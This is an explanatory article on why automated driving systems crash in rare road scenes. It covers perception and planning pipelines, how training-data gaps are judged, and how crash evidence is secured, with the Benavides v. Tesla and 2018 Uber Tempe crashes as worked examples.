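# Long-tail road scenes behind automated driving crashes

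## How automated driving works and what makes a road scene long-tail

In automated driving, software continuously controls a road vehicle's steering, braking and acceleration. Driver assistance does this in ordinary cars while a person at the wheel supervises. A driverless car does all the driving within limits its maker sets, with no human driver responsible. Engineers build the software for both partly from recordings of past driving, and both have crashed in scenes that those recordings seldom contain, such as a trailer across the road, a parked fire engine or a person under the car. Engineers call such rare scenes the "long tail", after a graph that ranks kinds of road scene from most to least common. A few kinds account for nearly all driving, and the many kinds that are each very rare form the graph's long, thin tail.

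### One braking decision

An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, and a van is stopped in its lane some way ahead. Most makers publish little about what their software does next, but the open-source driving system Autoware documents the steps.

Automated driving starts with sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cameras capture the colour and lettering the car needs to read traffic lights and signs. Radar measures speed and works through the rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view, as the robotaxi company Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

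Perception, which detects, classifies and tracks what is around the vehicle, then has to find the van in all this. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a default set-up in which the lidar points take two routes. On one, a neural network called CenterPoint picks out candidate objects, gives each a class and a score, and drops those below 0.35. The network covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, which is five and a half seconds of travel at 50 km/h and two and a half at 110. The other route uses no machine learning. A filter removes the ground points, a clustering routine groups the rest by distance, and every cluster on a lane becomes an object. Autoware's developers include this route for things that the network detects badly.

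Both routes feed a tracker, which matches detections from one moment to the next. It assigns the van an identity and estimates its speed, which is zero here. The tracker updates ten times a second, and the car travels about 1.4 metres between updates. A prediction step then extends each object's path along the lanes of a stored map.

Planning decides how the car responds. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a module that lowers the planned speed so that the car stops before reaching an object on its path. Planning outputs a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a target position and speed for every tenth of a second. A separate validator checks the trajectory, and control converts it into brake commands.

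Each step works on the output of the step before it. If the network gives the van a score of 0.34 and the clustering also fails, perhaps because the ground filter removed too many points, the tracker receives no object to track, and the stopping rule is not triggered even if it is sound. Autoware partly bypasses this chain by also sending the unclassified obstacle points straight to planning for emergency stops. Lowering the score threshold would let through more odd-looking vans, but also more false detections, which cause false braking (braking for a hazard that is not there). *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists such compounding errors, and the loss of information between steps, among the standing weaknesses of the modular design.

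### Learned parts and written rules

In Autoware's default configuration, the CenterPoint detector is trained on data, while engineers hand-coded the clustering, tracking, map-based prediction and planning. Learned versions of prediction and planning are available as options. The default roughly follows the traditional design, in which perception is mostly learned and planning and control are mostly hand-coded.

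In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe end-to-end driving as a single optimisation problem. The system turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, and during training the error in the final output is used to adjust every layer back to the raw input. Their main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The term covers a variety of systems, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it overloaded. The paper points out that such systems keep internal structure and are end-to-end because developers train the parts together to optimise the final driving behaviour.

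Waymo has also merged many small models into fewer large ones, but it keeps an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It objects to pure end-to-end networks because it is hard to tell how they reached a decision. Waymo has a commercial stake in this argument, since the rivals it warned about in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) hope a single model will let them catch up quickly. The objection still matters in crash investigations, because a modular system can leave a list of detected objects that investigators can check for the van, while a pure end-to-end system may not produce one.

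Rare scenes are difficult for both designs. Engineers cannot write a rule for every situation, so a rule-based planner fails in situations they did not anticipate. A network that learns by copying human drivers has few or no examples of rare situations to copy, and Nebot and Berrio Perez add that people react inconsistently when something strange happens. Developers usually respond by training the network again on collected and simulated edge cases (a loose industry term for unusual situations), with rewards for safe outcomes. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are generally enthusiastic about Tesla's approach, concede that the fidelity of the simulation and the design of the rewards limit how much of this training carries over to the road.

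### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), restates these levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
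|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates | Stay fully engaged in driving throughout |
| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers, brakes and accelerates together in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in driving throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Take back control when the system requests it |
| 4 (driverless car) | Does all the driving in certain circumstances | Nothing, while the car stays within them |
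| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

An automation level describes whichever feature is switched on, so one car can change level during a trip. It also describes the role that the design assigns to each party, regardless of what that party actually does. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. NHTSA applies similar logic to prototypes, counting a test vehicle built to become a driverless car as an automated driving system even while a safety operator sits inside.

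Automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, falls outside the levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. A car with driver assistance may therefore have two systems that can brake for the van, the driver assistance and the emergency braking, in addition to the human driver.

In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what the scale makes clear and what its users understand, though they also judged that a clearly better one would be hard to devise. The scale fits the newest Level 2 products least well. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe cars that drive to a chosen destination, mostly without any intervention, while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over instantly. The driver's job is now mainly to respond to the rare scene the car can't handle, after hours of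 not having to intervene.

### The training distribution and the long tail

A system's training distribution is the mix of scenes its learned parts were trained on, including how often each kind of scene appears. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the scenes the car encounters on the road. For example, a fleet trained on recordings from a dry city encounters a shift when it drives through snow in another city, even if snow is common there.

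A long-tail scene is a rare kind of road situation, but there are so many such kinds that together they are not rare. A scene can be long-tail even when the training recordings have the same distribution of scenes as the road. For example, if a loose horse appears once in ten million miles in both, the detector still has almost no examples of horses to learn from.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenes, such as those involving debris, construction or special vehicles. Automatic criteria picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept some 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would drive about 300 long-tail miles. The share depends heavily on what the researchers decided to count, and the rarity of one particular scene is harder to calculate.

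Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer a formal test of unfamiliarity. Let $x$ be a new sensor reading, $y$ its correct label and $P_D$ the distribution of the training data $D$. The reading is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

The definition sets no cut-off for similarity, and since no two camera images are identical, whether a scene is a corner case depends heavily on what counts as similar. Schmidt and colleagues estimate the similarity of whole images partly from distances between them in a network's internal representation. The definition correctly treats unfamiliarity as depending on both the scene and the data set. Fog, for example, stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough foggy images.

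A scene can also be common on the road but rare in the data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classifies night driving as long-tail because 88% of the scenes in its data set take place by day, even though night comes every day. "Long-tail" can therefore mean rare on the road or rare in the data, and it helps to check which one a writer means.

Researchers disagree about how to make automated driving systems handle rare scenes better. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that learned systems generalise well within their training distribution but are brittle outside it, and that they need common-sense reasoning more than they need more data. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect more from scale, because a model trained on a vast range of situations copes better with new ones. The main point of disagreement seems to be how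 much rare scenes resemble one another, and so how much training on some helps with the rest. Waymo uses both approaches. Its cars have a vision-language model that can help interpret scenes such as a police officer's hand signals at a collision, but Waymo reports that such models are too slow for real-time control. An emergency stop therefore still depends on the faster parts of the system.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

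Earlier researchers sorted unusual scenes by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks them by how hard they are to detect, from faulty pixels to whole sequences of events. Four kinds are enough for judging most crashes.

A road scene may be long-tail because it contains an object missing from the training data, such as a sofa lying in the lane. The rest of the image is ordinary, but a detector may misclassify the sofa or give it a confidence score so low that the detection is discarded.

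A scene can be long-tail because a known object is in an unusual position. Training data include many views of lorries from behind or alongside, but far fewer of a trailer broadside across the carriageway, as in the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida. Whether such a scene counts as unfamiliar depends on the network. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location.

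Familiar objects may also appear in a new combination. At a roadworks site, for example, cones close a lane that the stored map shows as open, and a worker with a paddle waves cars into the oncoming lane. The perception system may identify the worker and every cone correctly, but the planning system may still have no suitable response.

The car's sensors may instead capture familiar objects poorly, for example when an ordinary hatchback ahead is in thick fog or low sun washes out half the image. These conditions change the whole sensor reading but not its content, so in the notation above, $P_D(x)$ is close to zero but $P_D(y)$ is not.

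Rare objects, layouts, behaviours and weather often occur together, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026), which uses road works as its standard case.

### Rare inside the limits, common outside them

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker says the system is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as "when and where a feature is specifically designed to function". It may not match the training distribution, which is the mix of conditions in the data used to train the system.

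A scene can be rare and still be well inside the domain. In one of the logs that Xu and colleagues collected, a scooter falls in the car's way. This can happen on any dry city street where a robotaxi is supposed to cope, so narrowing the domain to such streets does not rule it out. *Dash2Sim* makes the more general point that even within a fixed domain, each extra hour of driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare ones become steadily more expensive to collect.

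A scene can also be common but outside the domain. Schmidt and colleagues mention Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler that operate only in traffic jams. For such a system, a pedestrian on a city crossing and a motorway with freely flowing traffic are both outside the domain. Schmidt and colleagues also found that an earlier taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although it is the normal condition for these systems.

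If a crash happened outside the system's operational design domain, an investigator will want to know why the system was running there, and the rarity of the scene may hardly matter. The public cannot always find out whether a vehicle was inside its domain, because NHTSA lets companies claim that this information is confidential.

### Did unfamiliarity cause the crash?

*nuReasoning* (2026) counts a driving clip as valuable long-tail material only if the unusual element clearly changed what the car did, for example by making it brake, swerve or wait. This excludes the many strange things that appear beside the road without affecting anyone's driving. The test needs an addition for crashes, because a car that hits something has often kept driving normally when it should have stopped. In those cases, the investigator has to ask whether the car would have stopped for something more familiar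 in the same place.

A familiar scene can also be dangerous. A child running out from behind a parked car may be well represented in the training data, but the collision may still be hard to avoid because there is so little time to react. In other crashes, the system detects the obstacle but a badly chosen rule delays braking, a sensor fails, or the person supervising the system isn't watching. Any of these can happen in a scene that also contains something odd, and people remember the odd thing. Investigators should therefore establish whether unfamiliarity or something else caused each crash.

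## Collecting the evidence and learning what the system was trained on

To judge whether an unfamiliar scene caused a crash, an investigator has to know what the car recorded in the seconds before it and what the developers had trained the system on. Crash records can be lost within hours. Training records usually last longer, but the maker rarely shares them.

### What to secure, and in what order

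The wreck should stay switched off and disconnected from any network. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified in the lawsuit Benavides v. Tesla, warned that powering up a Tesla's automation computer, which holds the crash data, starts automatic processes that can include software updates. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how that case nearly lost its main evidence this way. A specialist should copy the data from the storage chips without starting the computer. On the same day, the investigator should tell the maker and any fleet operator in writing to keep whatever the car has already uploaded.

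After that, the order depends mainly on how fast each kind of evidence disappears.

| Order | Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw sensor data | The images, lidar points and radar returns that perception had to work with | The car keeps a short stretch and records over it |
| 2 | Automation logs | Whether the system was on, what it detected, the path it planned and the warnings it gave | The car deletes its copy after uploading it |
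| 3 | Video | The scene roughly as a person would have seen it | Nearby shops and passing buses record over their footage within days or weeks |
| 4 | Software version | The exact program, settings and map in use | An over-the-air update replaces them |
| 5 | Remote-operator records | What staff saw, what they told the car to do and how long each message took | The company deletes them on a schedule |
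| 6 | Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts and airbags | Fire destroys the unit, or a later impact replaces an unlocked record |
| 7 | Design documents | The operational design domain, object classes, tests and known weaknesses | Newer versions replace old ones, and the engineers who can explain them leave |

The event data recorder, a small memory usually housed in the airbag controller, is the best known of the vehicle's data sources and the least informative about perception. The long-standing US standard calls for speed and braking data from the five seconds before a crash, sampled twice a second. A rule NHTSA issued in December 2024 raises this to 20 seconds and ten samples a second for newer cars. These data can show that nobody braked, but not whether the software had detected a trailer.

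Pedal data can change the focus of an investigation. After a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature. An investigator with only the video might have spent months studying why Autopilot failed to recognise the house.

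Investigators need the automation logs and raw sensor data to tell whether the sensors missed an obstacle or the software detected it and the car hit it anyway. The logs from the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 were complete enough for investigators to tell.

### Recorders for automated driving

The US standard for event data recorders applies to cars whose makers choose to fit one, and it doesn't require the recorder to store whether driver assistance was on. The European Union and China require event data recorders in new cars, but these too mainly record the car's motion and its occupants' restraints.

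A separate set of rules covers systems that do the whole driving task. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These logs show whether the driver or the system was driving, but little about what the perception system reported. China's standard GB 44497-2024, which began to apply to newly approved models in January 2026, also covers data on the car's surroundings. California goes furthest towards preserving raw data. Its vehicle code requires the driverless cars it permits to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

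Most of these automation rules start at Level 3, so if a Level 2 car crashes while steering itself, the only data available may be what its maker chose to keep.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that cars with automated driving systems tend to have advanced recording and data links, while many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on. Some cannot send a crash record to the maker.

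### Who can make the maker hand it over

The NTSB investigates a small number of road crashes in depth to find the probable cause and recommend changes, but it can't order a recall. It can subpoena records, and it brings the manufacturer's engineers into the fact-finding. The engineers help the Board read proprietary logs, but this makes it partly dependent on the company it is investigating. Federal law keeps the Board's conclusions out of civil damages trials, although the factual reports in its public dockets are often the best technical record of a crash that outsiders can get.

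NHTSA can order any person to file reports or answer questions, and it can pursue a recall. It warns that companies that fail to answer its crash-reporting order fully, truthfully and on time risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency looks for defects across a fleet, so it tends to act on patterns. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such case, involving driver-assistance software that owners add to cars from other makers. All five crashes were into stopped vehicles. An investigation like this may end in a recall without fully explaining any single crash. It also depends on companies being candid, and in 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise was not candid with NHTSA at first.

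A US lawsuit can reach further into a company's files, because the injured side can demand documents, question engineers under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal. One Florida family has asked for sanctions that would end the case in its favour, alleging that Tesla repeatedly withheld records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The same powers apply to automation logs and training records, though this case doesn't involve Autopilot. But judges often seal technical documents, and a settlement can keep the evidence from coming out at trial. Tesla has continued to settle, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports.

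The European Union has no equivalent of the NTSB for road crashes. Police and prosecutors usually hold the wreck, while the national authority that approved the vehicle model holds the technical file and can demand tests or corrective action. Approval in one member state is valid in the others, so the wreck and the file may be in different countries, and an investigator may have to ask for both.

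Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can demand information, enter premises and seize evidence. Their purpose is to prevent further harm, not to assign blame. The government plans to have the Act fully working in the second half of 2027. The inspectors will cover only vehicles authorised as self-driving, so the police will handle crashes involving driver assistance.

In China, traffic police assign responsibility for a crash, the market regulator investigates defects and oversees recalls, and the industry ministry controls which models can go on sale. These bodies have considerable power over manufacturers but seldom publish a technical account of an individual crash, so outsiders often have to rely on the company's statement.

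### The Standing General Order

For many US crashes, the earliest official record is the report a company files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. A company named in the order must report a qualifying crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system hands back control, or the driver grabs the wheel, just before the collision.

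A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. It set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated driving systems, but companies must still report crashes below the threshold if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It also ended one-day reports, empty monthly reports and most duplicate filing. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version left out crashes that companies used to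 report and did little about underreporting.

NHTSA has since decided to leave the order as it is. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, the agency asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years and said it plans to write the order into permanent regulations. It turned down requests to add fleet mileage, near misses and independent verification, because the order is meant as an early warning and checking each report first would slow it down. That seems fair for an early warning, but without mileage the data can't give a crash rate, and without near misses they contain none of the strange scenes in which a car narrowly avoided crashing.

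The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year and 5,400 for automated driving systems. An investigator can use them to find similar crashes, but not to measure how often such crashes happen. A maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than a maker that waits for owners to call, and makers never learn of some crashes. A company that receives new information must update its report, but has no duty to seek it. Under the order, companies can also ask to keep the software version and written narrative confidential, and these are the most useful fields for judging whether a scene was unusual and whether a later release handles it.

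### Why the training set is seldom in the file

The order's report form has no questions about training data, and the recorder rules above do not require makers to preserve any. Investigators could often demand the data but have little reason to, because NHTSA can establish a defect, and a jury can find a maker liable, on evidence that the car behaved dangerously, regardless of its training data.

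Obtaining the training data is also difficult in practice. A training set may contain millions of video clips showing identifiable people, and makers treat it as a trade secret. A car company that buys its perception software from a supplier may never have had the data. The set also keeps changing, because developers add clips, correct labels and mix in simulated scenes between releases. A full copy of the recordings would still lack the sampling weights, which determine how often training repeats each kind of clip.

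A narrower request is more likely to succeed. An investigator can ask for a frozen copy, or at least a dated inventory, of the data used to train the software in the crashed car, along with the labelling instructions, the number of examples per class and the sampling weights. If the maker refuses or no longer has these, the investigator can still try to learn about the training data indirectly.

### Indirect routes to the training data

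Makers' own statements are the easiest evidence to get. An engineer's sworn admission that the data contained no overturned lorries is strong evidence, because it can hurt the company. A press statement that the scene was unprecedented deserves less trust, because a maker may prefer blaming a rare scene to admitting that it set a threshold too high. A claim of having trained on millions of trailers also proves little without a count of how many were lying across a lane.

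A class list gives the labels that a detector can assign. Annotators of the public research data set nuScenes used 23 classes, including ambulances, police vehicles, wheelchairs and animals, but its standard detection task uses ten and ignores all four of these. A class list can therefore prove that a detector had no label for an ambulance, but not that the training images contained no ambulances or that the car had no other way to detect one. Autoware's clustering method, for instance, needs no label to turn a group of lidar points into an obstacle.

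Test catalogues show which scenes developers or regulators anticipated. UN Regulation 157 includes a test in which the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary one. A maker that has passed this test can hardly call the situation unforeseeable, though the test may have been run in clear weather with an ordinary car as the obstacle. A scene's absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence of what developers considered, since they may train on scenes that they never formally test.

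To replay the scene, investigators feed the recorded sensor data through the same software, with the same settings, the same map and preferably the same hardware. The replay should first reproduce the detections in the original log. If it doesn't, the investigators have changed something and should find out what. A faithful replay can prove that the failure is repeatable and show where it appears. It can't show directly how the car would have driven after an earlier detection, because the recorded images no longer match the car's position once the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. For that, investigators need a simulator that generates new sensor data as the car moves. Openpilot's code and trained models are public, which is unusual, so outsiders with the recording can attempt a replay without the developer's help.

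Investigators can get closer to the cause by altering one feature at a time. In an invented example, a car running Autoware hits a white trailer lying broadside, and the replay gives the trailer a score of 0.21, below the default threshold of 0.35. Turning the trailer so that its rear faces the car, with the distance and light unchanged, raises the score to 0.80. Painting the broadside trailer red raises it only to 0.24, so orientation affects the score far more than colour does.

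The edited images need a control, because a network may react to the editing itself. If the investigators rebuild the unaltered scene in their simulator and the detector's score jumps from 0.21 to 0.50, the simulator caused the change. They should also change features in pairs. When a detector fails only on the combination of a broadside trailer and low sun, removing either one prevents the failure, and a careless investigator could name whichever they tested first as the cause. Done well, these tests show which features the software is sensitive to, but they don't prove that training examples were missing, since poor labels or weak sensor coverage of a flat surface could give the same result.

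If the maker allows it, investigators can test coverage directly by searching the training data for near matches to the crash scene. One method, suggested by Schmidt and colleagues' idea of measuring similarity inside a network, is to convert the scene and every training clip into the network's internal representation, rank the clips by their distance from the scene, and have people inspect the closest few hundred. The investigators need to decide beforehand what counts as a match, and to run the same search for an ordinary scene from the same road. If they found forty thousand matches for a lorry seen from behind but only three for the broadside trailer, that would be good evidence of a gap in the training data.

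The search has to cover the data as they stood when the developers built the crashed car's software, because makers often collect similar scenes afterwards. It should also use a second network to measure similarity. A detector that confuses trailers with overhead signs may represent the two as similar, so the matches it finds could reflect the same error that caused the crash. Even if the search clearly finds few matches, it proves only that the scene was rare in the data. The case for a causal link is much stronger when the altered-scene tests show that the same rare feature made the software fail.

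### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The trip was about 100 miles and ended on a two-lane county road, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee told police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down", according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

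Thadani and Siddiqui report that right after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, whose servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was normal practice. An Autopilot engineer later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy too, although Tesla eventually said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

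About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician there worked on the media computer and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician testified that they had never powered up the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that that computer had been transmitting data during the visit.

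In 2024 the plaintiffs got both computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching the Autopilot computer on to see what it held, which the hacker strongly opposed. After the two sides agreed terms, the hacker searched a forensic copy and within minutes found the data, still marked for deletion, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received them. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering them. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that data from a similar crash today could not be recovered.

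In the recovered snapshot, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. At 62 mph, the car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Full braking on a dry road takes roughly 160 feet, so the car could have stopped just in time if it had braked immediately on detecting the vehicle. Braking only once it detected the pedestrian would have roughly halved its speed at impact.

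Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed an attentive driver would have had time to react. The company also said that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car never warned McGee that the road was ending. The snapshot is consistent with both accounts. It is also evidence against the car having failed to detect what it hit, because the car had detected both the vehicle and the pedestrian. A record of one crash can't show whether Tesla had trained Autopilot on enough roads that end at a T-junction.

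The jury didn't need to decide that. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system had failed to alert McGee. Koopman and Nelson, two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), also focused on road restrictions and inadequate driver monitoring, and neither suggested that the missing data had angered the jury. But a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

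In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. Electrek (2026) reports that the company owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and had earlier turned down a chance to settle for $60 million. Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or amend the judgment. Judge Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

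Tesla's appeal was still undecided in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). With compensation of $43 million, that limit would cut the punitive award to about $129 million.

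## Finding the step that failed, with the 2018 Uber crash as an example

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was developing into a driverless car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated car. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the logs record in detail what the software did with that information.

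### A procedure for placing the failure

An investigator should first put all the records on one timeline, with the impact at zero, and calculate the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. An error after that moment can only have made the impact more severe. The investigator then checks six steps in order, comparing the logs with what was on the road.

| Step | Sign of failure in the logs | Likely mistake |
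|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The raw data contain no usable trace of an object that was in range and in view | Judging what the sensors captured from a dashcam video |
| Detection | The raw data show the object, but the object list has no entry for it | Checking only the final list, after the software has dropped low-scoring candidates |
| Classification | The label is wrong or keeps changing | Assuming that the wrong label caused the crash, when the car should brake for any solid object in its path |
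| Tracking | The object's identity, speed or history resets while it keeps moving | Taking continuous detection for continuous tracking |
| Prediction | The predicted path differs from the one the object took | Blaming the prediction software for an error that came from an earlier step |
| Action | Braking comes late or is too weak after the software has predicted a collision | Treating any slowing as a response to the hazard |

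An error in one step passes to later steps, so several usually look wrong at once, and the earliest abnormal one is not always the cause. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes an automated method that checks each suspect module against the logs and picks the one that best explains the crash.

A stronger test is to correct the output of one step, rerun the later steps and see whether the car brakes before the deadline. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to show why this is necessary. The predicted path was wrong, but the path alone isn't enough to tell whether the prediction software was faulty or had received a wrong label from perception. *ROCAS* (2024) automates such reruns, changing both the physical scene and the software's settings, but it needs a simulation of the crash.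 *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes working from the recording alone. This avoids rebuilding the scene but can't confirm a cause by experiment.

If correcting either of two steps would have prevented the crash, both belong in the finding. The location of the repair is weak evidence of which steps failed. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 robotics bugs and found that failures often span several components even when the fix is in a single file.

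### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane of a dry, street-lit road with a 45 mph limit. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. Herzberg was walking across the road from the central reservation, on the car's left, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the timeline, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object.

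| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | 44 mph, about 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No response |
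| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel; 39 mph |

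The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Some news reports give slightly different times because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary findings. KJZZ (2018), for example, gives six seconds and 1.3 seconds.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal", a default assumption that depended on its label. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually had the goal of travelling along it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted they would stay where they were. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stand still or travel alongside the car.

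### When braking would have worked

Police tests at the site found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9.0 m/s². From 44 mph (19.7 m/s), its stopping distance was

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21.5 \text{ m},$$

or about 70 feet.

Uber's software could not brake that hard. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and increased it by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the limit took 1.4 seconds. In that time, the car would have travelled 83 feet and slowed only to 33 mph. It would then have needed another 51 feet to stop, for a total of about 134 feet.

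| Braking starts (seconds before impact) | Distance left | Full braking | Braking within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 350 feet | Stops 280 feet short | Stops 215 feet short |
| 3.9 | 243 feet | Stops 170 feet short | Stops 110 feet short |
| 2.6 | About 160 feet | Stops 90 feet short | Stops 25 feet short |
| 1.5 | About 90 feet | Stops 20 feet short | Hits her at 25 to 30 mph |
| 1.2 | About 70 feet | Stops just short | Hits her at 30 to 35 mph |
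| 0.2 | About 12 feet | Hits her at about 36 mph | Barely slows |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before the crash, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds. The braking calculation assumes the brakes respond instantly. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, if the car had begun full braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph.

To avoid the crash, the car therefore had to start braking by about 1.1 seconds before impact with full braking, or slightly over two seconds before impact within Uber's limits. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had to brake within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, which is 2.1 seconds before impact. The Board seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop from the time to impact. This is stricter than necessary, because a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance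 it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The extra second leaves a driver some time to reach the pedal.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false braking. The delay made the impact harder, but even if the software had immediately braked as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph or more. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. The faster build-up alone would shorten the stopping distance from 134 feet to about 102 feet.

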